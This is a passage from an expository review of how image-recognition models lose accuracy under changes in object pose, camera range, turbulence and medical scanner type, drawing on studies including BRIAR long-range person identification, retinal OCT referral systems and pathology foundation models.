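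EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images by a method called Noisy Student, had the smallest loss, 14.5 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so photographs did worst as a group, and those trained on its 14-million-image version came in between. But the number of images didn't explain all the differences. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on much less data, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, didn't beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny suggest SWAG didn't do better partly because its training, unlike EfficientNet-L2's, didn't include artificially rotated and sheared copies of its images.

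Those rotated copies are flat, so they show no new surfaces of the object. EfficientNet-L2 was very robust when the researchers rotated whole images, but less robust when they turned the object in depth. All the networks did worst at about 90° and somewhat better at larger angles, perhaps because a half turn brings the familiar side of an object back into view, though upside down.

Combining changes lowered accuracy further. For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and shrunk was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. If a network gets 90% right after rotation and 80% right after shrinking, this rule predicts 72% for both. Even EfficientNet-L2 fell to about 75% when the researchers combined rotation around three axes with a smaller size. The rule is relevant to cases like the Air Force's, where several conditions changed together, but nobody has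 checked whether it holds for a new sensor.

Accuracy fell less on real objects than on computer models. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. On ten classes, average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Such videos show the back of a bench, which photographers may neglect, but never its underside. A recogniser used only on upright objects seen from eye level may therefore lose much less accuracy than the tests on computer models suggest.

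### A harder test, and an exception

Abbas and Deny were also among the researchers behind a less encouraging study. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used 51 computer models without any background and showed each one upright and in one or two unusual poses. The question was always a choice between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. They tested five networks that label images, seven vision-language models (which process both pictures and text), and 24 people. These are the percentages of correct answers:

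| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
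| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The average image network lost more than 32 points, even though the five included SWAG and all had been among the more robust networks in the earlier study. Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. They showed EfficientNet-L2 180 random rotations of each object, then picked one that it recognised and, where they could, one that it didn't. EfficientNet-L2 had therefore failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures, a far higher proportion than for random poses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures it had recognised and 54.2% on those it hadn't. If its failures had made up 14.5% of the test, equal to its loss of accuracy in the earlier study, the average would have been about 76% instead of 67%.

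Three other differences made the new test harder. The objects were rotated around all three axes at once, which in the earlier study had lowered every network's score by a further 6 to 16.5 points. The wrong label was one that EfficientNet-L2 had rated plausible, such as "matchstick" for a stretcher. And EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network of 2022, was excluded because it had been used to create the questions. However, choosing between two labels is normally much easier than choosing among a thousand, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

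Ollikka and colleagues say that training set size made no difference to the networks' performance, except for Gemini's. Their test is too small to support this. With 96 rotated pictures, chance shifts a network's score by about five points, and the five networks were all chosen for doing well. SWAG scored highest, at 70.1%, but the test can't show whether its 3.6 billion training images helped. The comparison of 38 networks on more than 25,000 pictures is better evidence, and it supports combining large training sets with large networks.

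Gemini's scores are hard to explain because Google has published little about how it trained the models. Their training data may have included more images, or more rotated objects, than the other models' data. Computer models of the test objects were available online, so the data may have included some of those objects, though online previews presumably show most of them upright. Unlike the image networks, Gemini received the two possible labels with each picture and could check both against it, but so could GPT-4o and Claude, which did worse. The researchers left out a few pictures that Gemini declined to answer for safety reasons, and rewording the question lowered its score on EfficientNet-L2's failures from 95% to 91%, but neither effect is nearly enough to explain the gap with the other models.

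All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what current models can do. Still, Gemini 1.5 came close to human accuracy on this test, which counts against the idea that all neural networks must fail on views they rarely see in training.

### People with more and less time

People with unlimited time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, taking about two seconds on average. To limit the time, Ollikka and colleagues flashed each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds and immediately covered it with flickering coloured noise, because the brain can otherwise keep working from the lingering impression. At 40 milliseconds, accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%, close to the image networks' average, while accuracy on upright objects fell much less.

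People need longer to recognise an object in an unusual pose, which fits older experiments. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name a drawing the further it was rotated from upright. An image network, by contrast, performs the same amount of computation for every picture. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that extra processing in the brain may be what makes human vision robust, and that AI systems might benefit from something similar.

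The experiment can't show what this processing is. The brain may be gathering more evidence from a noisy signal, or later visual areas may be sending information back to earlier ones. Eye movements could also help, but probably not in the first 150 milliseconds, when nearly two-thirds of the improvement took place. The last ten points are harder to interpret, because in the unlimited condition people saw the two labels beside the picture from the beginning, whereas in the timed conditions the labels appeared only after the picture had gone. Some of that gain may therefore come from knowing what to look for. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds doesn't have this problem, since only the exposure time changed.

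Nor do similar scores mean that hurried people and networks see in the same way. To compare their mistakes, the researchers counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong about a picture, and corrected for chance. If the observers' accuracies are p and q, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a fraction

c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the pictures. The measure, called error consistency, is the observed agreement minus c, divided by 1 − c. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of pictures by chance, so if they actually agree on 79%, their error consistency is 0.5.

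The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. All the networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw from its overall shape that it couldn't be one. The networks could tell a jellyfish from a lampshade, probably by the pattern on the jellyfish's body, but people had trouble doing so. Half the rotated pictures were chosen because one network had failed on them. This will have exaggerated the agreement among networks, but only because the others tended to fail on the same pictures.

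Gemini's performance complicates the question of whether machines need extra processing. The researchers asked it to answer in one or two words, so it could not reason in writing, yet it did nearly as well as people who took two seconds. This suggests that extra time isn't the only way to achieve robustness, although we don't know what the model did internally before it answered.

### Fifteen degrees at a time

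*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, December 2025) measured the effect of viewpoint in smaller steps and on a different task, segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object. The researchers tested seven encoders, the parts of foundation models that turn an image into features, on a collection of photographs showing real objects, including sofas, sinks and toy dragons, from many directions. They sorted the views into seven groups by their angle from the first view of each object, from 0° to 90° in steps of 15°.

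Without retraining the encoders, the researchers divided each reference photograph into small patches and stored each patch's features with its correct label. For each patch in a new photograph, the program found the 30 stored patches with the most similar features and combined their labels, giving closer matches more weight. If a sofa's arm has similar features from both angles, the program matches its patches to stored sofa patches. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If two regions of 100 pixels share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

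In the easiest version, the memory held views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, so no test view was more than 15° from a stored one. In the hardest, it held only views at 0°. The table gives the average score over 15 kinds of object and the background.

| Encoder | Four stored angles | One stored angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
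| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

To look for a sudden collapse, Lilova and colleagues divided each encoder's score at every angle by its score at 0°. They defined a breaking point as the first 15° step at which this ratio fell by at least 0.10. Only TIPS had one, when its ratio fell by 0.115 between 15° and 30°. C-RADIOv2's largest fall was 0.097, just under the threshold, and DINOv3's ratio never fell by more than 0.021 in one step.

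The threshold detects sudden drops but can miss a steady decline. An encoder that lost 0.09 at every step would have no breaking point, yet by 90° it would have lost more than half its score. This matters little for the better encoders, whose total losses were small. Their results extend Lohn's finding of mostly gradual decline to a change of viewpoint.

The researchers write that scores fell most steeply at the first shifts of viewpoint and then levelled off, although one of their captions places each encoder's largest drop between 15° and 30°. In the radar tests, the loss was also far larger over the first 15° than over the last. With the everyday objects, however, part of the first drop may have nothing to do with angle. The 0° views were already in the memory, so the step to 15° was also a step from stored photographs to new ones.

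The losses are also probably smaller than they would be for unfamiliar objects, because the stored and test views seem to show the same individual sofas and sinks. Recognising a sofa from a new side is easier when the model already knows that particular sofa, as AlexNet's failure on the seven extra objects showed.

The DINO family provides some further evidence that large-scale training helps. The original DINO dropped by 0.096 between the two versions of the test, while DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on much larger collections, dropped by about 0.035 each. All three learned without human labels, partly by matching the features of different crops and distortions of the same image, which may encourage features that stay stable when the view changes. But the later versions also changed the training method, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra images.

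## People seen at long range

In Alcorn and colleagues' test on computer models, changing only an object's distance was usually enough to cause an error. Moving an object straight back shrinks it in the image and puts more air between it and the camera, though it hides no surfaces. Both effects make people especially hard to recognise, because the differences between faces are small.

### From range to pixels

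A lens with focal length f forms an image of an object at range R on a scale of f/R, so an object of size L measures fL/R on the sensor. Dividing by the pixel pitch p, the spacing between neighbouring pixels, gives the number of pixels across the object:

n = fL / (pR)

With a 100 mm lens and a pixel pitch of 5 µm, a vehicle 4 m long is 80 pixels long in the image at 1 km. At 4 km it is 20 pixels long and covers one sixteenth of the area it did at 1 km.

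Faces run out of pixels much sooner. For a head 23 cm high with pupils 63 mm apart, the same sensor gives these numbers of pixels:

| Range | Head height, 100 mm lens | Between pupils, 100 mm lens | Head height, 1,200 mm lens | Between pupils, 1,200 mm lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 46 | 13 | 552 | 151 |
| 250 m | 18 | 5 | 221 | 60 |
| 500 m | 9 | 3 | 110 | 30 |
| 1,000 m | 5 | 1 | 55 | 15 |

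The formula gives the same pixel count n at twelve times the range if the lens is twelve times as long, but the extra pixels add detail only if the light reaching them is sharp. Diffraction blurs together points closer than about 1.22λR/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the lens opening. With the 1,200 mm lens, one pixel covers about 4 mm at 1 km, and separating points that close in green light takes an opening about 16 cm wide. A long lens also magnifies camera shake: a wobble of 0.01° moves the image by 3 or 4 pixels with the 100 mm lens and by 42 with the 1,200 mm lens.

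Air is harder to correct for than the lens. Light bends slightly as it passes through pockets of air at different temperatures, so the image blurs and warps. Physicists express the strength of this turbulence by a number written Cn². In evenly turbulent air, the blur has a width at the subject of roughly

b = λR/r₀, with r₀ = (0.16 k² Cn² R)^(−3/5) and k = 2π/λ

The width b grows as the range R to the power 1.6. In strong turbulence (Cn² = 10⁻¹⁴ m^(−2/3)) it is about 2 mm at 300 m, 7 mm at 650 m and 14 mm at 1 km. A longer focal length does not reduce it. The formula describes the average over time, but a single short exposure can be sharper, though warped.

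### Missing detail and unfamiliar appearance

A recogniser can fail at long range because the image no longer contains the detail it needs. Suppose one object has thin stripes with brightnesses 0, 100, 0, 100, and another is plain grey with a brightness of 50. Once each pixel covers one dark and one light stripe, both objects produce pixel values of 50, so no amount of training can teach a recogniser to tell them apart. Video sometimes helps, since frames taken from slightly different positions can together reveal detail finer than a pixel. It wouldn't help with these stripes, because a pixel exactly two stripes wide averages 50 wherever it falls.

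A recogniser can also fail when an image contains identifying detail, but in a form absent from its training data. Mild blur, air turbulence, video compression and a raised camera all change a face's appearance without removing everything that distinguishes it. More training can help with this kind of failure.

As with the wheat photographs, retraining helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar appearance from that of missing detail. If a recogniser trained on close images gets 90% right at close range and 40% at long range, and a copy trained on distant images gets 70% at long range, then unfamiliar appearance accounts for at least 30 of the 50 lost points. The other 20 may come from missing detail, but they may also come from too little training data or a poor choice of network, so missing detail accounts for at most 20 points.

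Another check is whether people can identify someone in a video where the recogniser fails. If they can, the video contains the necessary detail. If they can't, the video may still contain it, because a computer might use differences in brightness too faint for people to notice. A better algorithm can also serve as a check, since accuracy well above chance on the same footage proves that the footage contains usable information.

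Cameras with different lenses at the same distance can isolate the effect of pixel count, since the air and the person stay the same. *GaitFace* (2026), a dataset of people recorded at long distances, could be used for this comparison because it includes both optically zoomed face images and low-resolution face video.

### What BRIAR recorded

The largest body of evidence comes from Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to IARPA's *BRIAR* page, it began in November 2021 and aimed to identify people from 300 m or more away, through turbulent air and from raised or airborne cameras. IARPA's fact sheet, *BRIAR* (2025), gives the programme's length as 48 months.

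Before BRIAR, researchers had little long-range data. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven other long-range datasets and studies, dating from 2007 to 2024, none of which reached beyond 500 m. The paper's dataset, from the programme's first four collections, has more than 475,000 images and 3,450 hours of video of 1,760 people, at ranges up to 1,000 m and view angles up to 50°. About a third of these people appear only in indoor images and serve as distractors, extra identities that make a search harder.

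The outdoor volunteers stood facing set directions or walked about in a 10 m square while ground cameras, rooftop cameras and drones filmed them. Some pretended to take a phone call, stacked boxes or put on a weighted backpack. In Tennessee in late summer 2022, the cameras were up to 500 m away. Near Chicago in January 2023, the farthest was on a roof 720 m away, and cold and snow damaged some of the equipment. Jager and colleagues report that the volunteers in both collections overwhelmingly described themselves as white, so accuracy measured on them may not carry over to other groups.

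Aykac, Brogan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* that each person wears different clothes in the outdoor video and the indoor reference images, so a recogniser can't identify people by their clothes. No one in the test set appears in the training set.

The researchers divided the people in each BRIAR collection between the training and test sets, so both sets contain footage from the same cameras and sites, including rooftops, in similar weather. The test score of a system trained on BRIAR therefore measures how well it performs at long range after training on long-range footage.

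### How to score a search for a person

The recognisers described so far choose among fixed classes. A system for identifying people must handle people who were not in its training data, so it converts each image or video into a list of features and compares that list with those of the reference images, called the gallery. More similar lists get a higher score, and a pair counts as a match if its score passes a threshold.

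BRIAR uses three measures. In verification, the system decides whether two recordings show the same person. The testers set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepts, say, 0.1% of different-person pairs, and report the share of same-person pairs it accepts. In a closed search, the person is always in the gallery, and the score is the share of searches that rank the right person in the top 20. In an open search, the person may be absent, so the testers allow a false match in 1% of searches for absent people and report how often the system misses people who are present.

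An open search needs a much stricter threshold than verification. BRIAR's standard galleries hold about 880 people. If each comparison independently had a 0.1% chance of a false match, a search for someone not in the gallery would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁸⁰) of producing at least one. To reduce this to 1%, the chance per comparison must fall to about one in 88,000.

### Face, gait and body shape

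Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, tested a system called FarSight on 1,339 of these videos. FarSight finds and tracks each person, restores faces distorted by turbulence, and extracts separate features for face, gait and body shape. It then combines the three scores, giving more weight to scores from better images. During development, the main detector sometimes labelled traffic cones as people, so the researchers added a second detector to check each detection.

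All the test videos were filmed at long range, from raised cameras or from drones. In each cell below, the first figure is for videos with a visible face at least 20 pixels high, and the second is for videos in which the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable.

| Features used | Verification, true pairs accepted | Closed search, right person in top 20 | Open search, people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
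| Face | 66.4% / 30.7% | 80.0% / 42.9% | 57.1% / 82.5% |
| Gait | 66.3% / 61.2% | 93.2% / 90.6% | 75.9% / 78.3% |
| Body shape | 55.4% / 47.8% | 82.9% / 79.1% | 83.1% / 86.6% |
| All three | 83.1% / 65.0% | 95.5% / 91.0% | 44.9% / 69.3% |

Gait put the right person in the top 20 more often than the face did, even when the face was visible. In the open search, however, gait missed many more people than the face did. Gait seems to narrow the list of candidates well but leave too many similar ones for a confident match. The label "gait" may also be too narrow, since that part of FarSight receives cropped video frames and could pick up a person's build as well as their movement.

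Even when faces were visible, the combined system still missed 45% of people in the open search. If 10,000 people walked past under these conditions and ten of them were in the gallery, FarSight would correctly flag five or six and wrongly flag about a hundred. A human analyst could perhaps work with such a list, but a system that acted automatically on every match would usually act on the wrong person.

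An older version of FarSight accepted 48.7% of true pairs on the same face-visible videos, compared with 83.1% for the new one. With gait alone, the rate rose from 18.9% to 66.3%. Since the videos were the same, much of the information the older version failed to use must have been in them. Liu and colleagues replaced nearly every part of the system, so these results don't separate the effect of more training on distant footage from that of better networks. *FarSight* (2023), which introduced the older version, allowed false matches in 1% of pairs instead of 0.1%, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

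Removing turbulence from the images contributed little. On a smaller test with visible faces, restoration raised face verification from 62.9% to 64.1% and cut misses in the open search from 52.4% to 49.9%. These gains came from a restoration network trained to help recognition as well as to sharpen the picture. An earlier version without this training slightly lowered the closed-search score. Restoration can make a picture look better by inventing plausible facial features, which makes the identity less certain. The small gain might mean that turbulence had destroyed the detail, or that the face network was already robust to it. Many of the videos may also have had little turbulence to remove, since the test included raised cameras and drones.

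### What happens as the distance grows

FarSight's scores combine long ranges with steep views, so they don't show how accuracy changes with distance alone. Aykac and colleagues separated these conditions when they tested five systems on an earlier part of the data. Accuracy was very high at 3.8 m and lower beyond 250 m. At long range, most of the systems did better with the body alone than with the face alone, and combining the face, body and gait improved accuracy further.

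They also found that performance was worse from cameras looking down at more than 12° than from eye-level cameras, with all cameras within about 17 m of the person. The distances were similar, so a shortage of pixels is an unlikely cause, though a raised camera does hide part of the face. The newer systems did much better on these views than an older one that had not been updated for steep angles. This is consistent with the older system struggling because people look unfamiliar from above, but the newer systems were probably better in other ways too.

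The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition, has studied distance more directly. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) searched a gallery of 48,000 for cooperative people filmed through long lenses. Recognition was possible at 300 m even in high turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 m and above. This fits the formula for turbulent blur, in which the blur's width more than triples between those two distances. It doesn't prove that turbulence caused the drop, because the focal lengths and pixel counts could also have differed.

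Results varied widely between algorithms given the same footage, so the weaker ones were failing on videos that still contained usable information. Commercial algorithms have improved on less extreme video, such as footage of an airport concourse, where the best algorithm's miss rate fell from 35% in 2015 to 5% in 2024.

Liu and colleagues also report results from this evaluation on the BRIAR videos, with a single frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. FarSight missed 32% of people in the open search, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. Access to distant footage for training can't fully explain FarSight's lead, because STR, a system from another BRIAR team, missed 54%, about the same as the better commercial one. FarSight's 32% is lower than the 45% in the table above partly because this gallery was smaller and included sharper, mugshot-like pictures.

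NIST's list of the 11 participating developers doesn't include any BRIAR team, so the only source for FarSight's figure is Liu and colleagues' own paper. Commercial entrants had to run without graphics processors, and it's unclear whether FarSight did. The evaluation also isn't fully separate from the BRIAR programme, since NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) acknowledges funding from IARPA.

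### Drones at different heights

Detecting an object takes far fewer pixels than identifying a person, but its accuracy also depends on range. *TDBench* (2025) used a driving simulator to produce drone images from heights of 5 to 150 m and tested whether vision-language models could detect a vehicle in them. The field of view and image resolution stayed fixed, so an object at 150 m was one thirtieth as long in pixels as at 5 m.

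Accuracy generally fell with height, but the best height depended on the object:

| Object | Height with the best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bicycle or motorcycle | 5 m |
| Car | 10 m |
| Lorry or bus | 15 m |

The formula for n suggests why. With a fixed lens, the share of the picture that an object fills depends on its length divided by the height. This ratio is 0.4 for a 2 m motorcycle at 5 m, 0.45 for a 4.5 m car at 10 m, and 0.67 for a 10 m bus at 15 m. The models apparently did best when an object filled a fairly large part of the picture, whatever its actual size.

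Accuracy is also lower below the best height, even though objects cover more pixels there, so missing detail can't explain the drop. Cars seen from 5 m may extend beyond the picture or look unlike the cars in the training data. *Obstacle-aware Adaptive Informative Path Planning for UAV-based Target Search* (2019) found a similar peak for an older detector, YOLO, looking for a person in simulated images. YOLO did best at about 10 m and got significantly worse above 20 m.

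A simulated camera has no turbulence or shake unless someone adds them, so the decline at greater heights probably comes from the shrinking of the object. A smaller object shows less detail, but the model could also fail on a 15-pixel car because it was trained on too few small cars. *HIT-UAV* (2022) comes closer to separating these causes, using real thermal images from drones. One of the several detectors trained on these images, YOLOv4-tiny, still tended to lose precision on people as altitude rose. Training on drone images therefore doesn't seem to remove the loss, although a larger network or more training images from the greatest heights might have reduced it.

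## Medical images from a different scanner

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers can change the sensor and almost nothing else, because pathologists can put the same glass slide through five scanners. In the Air Force's test, by contrast, the angle changed along with the sensor, and in the drone-video experiment a new camera supplied nearly a third of the steep views. When the slide is identical, any difference in a recogniser's answers must come from how the scanner turned tissue into pixels.

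### What differs between machines

Slides vary before they reach the scanner because laboratories preserve tissue in different ways, cut sections of different thickness and use different batches of dye. The usual dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, but the exact shades depend on the recipe. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, distinguish these laboratory effects from those of the scanner, which include colour response, resolution, compression and software processing of the finished image. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, add that optics affect sharpness and light sources affect contrast.

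Machines that scan living patients differ in similar ways. The brightness values in an ordinary MRI scan have no fixed unit, so the same tissue can look bright on one machine and dim on another. CT software balances noise against sharpness when it builds an image, and the balance differs between manufacturers.

Rescaling pixel values can undo a uniform change in brightness, but not blur or heavy compression, which permanently remove detail. Noise adds a fine texture that a network may treat as a property of the tissue.

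### A two-stage system for retinal scans

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in three dimensions using reflected near-infrared light. It sorts patients by how urgently they need to see a specialist, into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only.

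The system has two stages. A segmentation network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 things, such as a layer of the retina, a sign of disease or an image artefact. A classification network then chooses the referral using only this tissue map. To train the segmentation network, eye doctors outlined the tissue by hand in 877 scans from a Topcon machine, marking only about three of the 128 slices in each. The classification network learned from the segmentation network's maps of 14,884 scans with known referrals. The full system combines five copies of each network.

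On 997 new patients scanned with the Topcon machine, the system chose the wrong referral 5.5% of the time. The two best specialists, working from the same scans alone, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time. De Fauw and colleagues then tried two machines from other manufacturers:

| Scanner | Test size | Error rate before retraining | New hand-outlined scans | Error rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
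| Topcon 3D OCT | 997 patients | 5.5% | – | – |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 patients | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 scans | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The researchers chose the Spectralis partly because its images look so different from the Topcon's. The segmentation network mislabeled the unfamiliar structures as additional retinal layers, and its five copies produced very different maps of the same eye. The classification network then received these inaccurate maps as input.

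The researchers repaired the system by retraining the segmentation network on the 152 new scans together with the 877 old ones, leaving the classification network unchanged. Errors fell from 54 to 4 among the 116 patients. Both tests used the same patients and scans, so the original failure can't have come from harder cases or missing detail. But with only four errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the system wasn't necessarily better on the Spectralis than on the Topcon. The Zeiss result is weaker still, because it amounts to six errors instead of ten.

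### Why retraining one stage was enough

A new scanner changes how a given tissue appears in a scan, but not which referral is right for that tissue. A patient with fluid under the retina needs the same care whichever machine took the picture. A single network that goes straight from scan to referral learns both relationships in the same weights. In the two-stage system, only the segmentation network processes the scanner's images, so what the classification network had learned about disease from nearly 15,000 scans remained usable.

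The new labels also provided more information than referral labels, each of which gives one of four answers for an entire scan. A slice measures 448 by 512 points, so outlining 527 slices from the Spectralis scans produced about 121 million labelled points. Neighbouring points are so alike that these are worth far less than 121 million separate examples.

The separation works only if the tissue map keeps all the information needed for the diagnosis. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that a map with one label per point may not do so for other diseases, for example where the diagnosis depends on fine differences in texture. The new maps must also contain errors similar to those in the old ones, because the classification network learned from automatically produced maps, and the maps from the Spectralis were evidently similar enough.

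The experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new data, because the researchers also changed the design of the segmentation network. They gave each type of scanner its own first few layers so that the network could translate both kinds of image into a common form. The recovery also doesn't prove that two stages were necessary. A single-stage network had the same 5.5% error rate on the Topcon scans, and De Fauw and colleagues don't report retraining it on Spectralis scans with referral labels. Retraining would probably have taken more scans, but how many more is unknown.

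Another option is to train on images from several scanners from the start. *Deep learning based retinal hard exudates quantification of optical coherence tomography* describes a segmentation model trained on three types of OCT device and reports that its performance didn't depend on the device. The model therefore doesn't need retraining for each of those three types, but it could still perform worse on a fourth.

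### Camelyon17: tumours at an unseen hospital

Few hospitals can scan every specimen on several machines, so researchers more often compare images from different hospitals, which changes several conditions at once. The best-known test of this kind is Camelyon17, one of the ten datasets that Koh and colleagues included in the WILDS benchmark because the shift in data lowered accuracy. Its images are patches of 96 by 96 pixels cut from slides of lymph nodes. The model classifies each patch by whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any breast cancer that has spread to the lymph node.

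The Camelyon17 slides come from five hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which reuses the dataset, trains models on 302,436 patches from three hospitals and tests them on 85,054 patches from another. The test sets from the training hospitals and the new hospital each have equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so a different rate of disease can't explain a lower score at the new hospital. According to Koh and colleagues, earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in data like these. So a model that fails on Camelyon17 may be failing because of differences in staining rather than the scanner.

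The patch counts make the test look more precise than it is. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides, so if each slide supplies the same number of patches, a model that gets every patch on one slide wrong loses ten percentage points. Two training runs that respond differently to the colour of one slide can therefore get quite different scores. The ordinary test probably overstates the models' accuracy, because its 33,560 patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and near-copies of training patches can raise the score, as they do with other random splits.

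### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same networks many times to study how training runs differ. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that all do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Which of these models it returns is more or less arbitrary.

Suppose a model detects eye disease from two measurements, a (the size of a lesion) and c (its colour), using the score wa + (1 − w)c. A positive score means disease. On every camera in the training set, a and c happen to be equal, so the score equals a for any w. The training data therefore don't favour any particular w, and the model's random starting values determine it. A new camera records colours differently, which lowers c by 1. For a patient with a = 0.5, a model with w = 0.9 gives a score of 0.4, which is still correct, but a model with w = 0.2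 gives −0.3 and misses the disease.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Every retrained copy would tend to learn the same shortcut, and only different data would discourage it. With underspecification, some copies may already work well, and testing them on images from the new camera could show which ones do.

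The test on photographs of the retina gives some evidence of this. Researchers tested ten copies of a model on images from a camera type absent from training. Besides finding that the calibration of two copies diverged, they compared the AUC (the same ranking measure as AUROC) of all ten. It varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation was expected, because there were only 287 images from the new camera and 3,712 in the ordinary test. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). This doesn't show that the copies were worse on average on the new camera.

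One suggested remedy is to test models on matched sets, in which the same case appears several times with one condition changed, such as the same slides scanned on several machines.

### The scanner's signature in foundation models

Since 2023, most work on tissue slides has moved to foundation models, which turn each patch of a slide into a list of features. A hospital or company then trains a small classifier on these features for a particular task. If the features differ between scanners, every classifier built on them has to handle the difference. Developers hoped that very large and varied training sets would remove this difference.

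The problem persisted in 2025. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that the features of every model they tested contained a lot of information about the medical centre an image came from. Virchow2 was the only model whose features reflected the type of cancer more strongly than the centre. According to a summary of their figures in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, a classifier could identify the centre from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

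In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection used in much of this research, each code for a contributing site belongs to one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognises the site can use it as a shortcut, inferring the type of cancer without using any information about the cells.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB, and found deficits in all 20 models it covered. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at which patches have the most similar features. Let SO be the number of near neighbours that show the same kind of tissue but come from another centre, and OS the number that show a different kind of tissue from the same centre. Then

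robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

If 60 of a patch's neighbours share only its tissue type and 40 share only its centre, the index is 0.6. Scores in the benchmark ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, so in the worst models a patch's neighbours were slightly more likely to share its centre than its tissue type.

Each centre has its own staining, patients and habits, so these results don't isolate the effect of the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues isolated it by scanning 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines from three manufacturers. They ran the images through 14 models, including an older network trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the models produced features that varied markedly with the scanner, and none was reliably robust. Images from two Hamamatsu machines of the same type were indistinguishable to the eye, while those from a Grundium and a Philips scanner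 differed clearly in colour.

Thiringer and colleagues say that robustness isn't a simple function of training data, model size or how new the model is. In PathoROB, the amount of training data correlated with robustness at 0.69. The two findings are compatible, since a correlation of that size leaves about half the variation between models unexplained, and PathoROB measured differences between centres. More data probably helps, but the amount of data is a poor predictor of whether a particular model will tolerate a particular scanner.

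### What the signature costs

A scanner can leave a detectable signature in its images without harming a classifier, because the classifier could ignore it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a paper on foundation models for brain MRI, gives a reason for caution in its title. If the site can be decoded from features before pretraining, decoding it afterwards doesn't show that pretraining made the model depend on it. To find out whether the signature does harm, researchers have to measure its effect on the model's predictions.

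An older result suggests that changing scanners can severely reduce performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks that find dividing cells in breast tumours, using 200 cases and four scanners. The F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are right, averaged 0.683 when networks were trained and tested on the same scanner, and 0.325 when they were trained on a single different scanner. A standard measure of how much two scanners' images differ could not have predicted which pairs of scanners would cause these losses.

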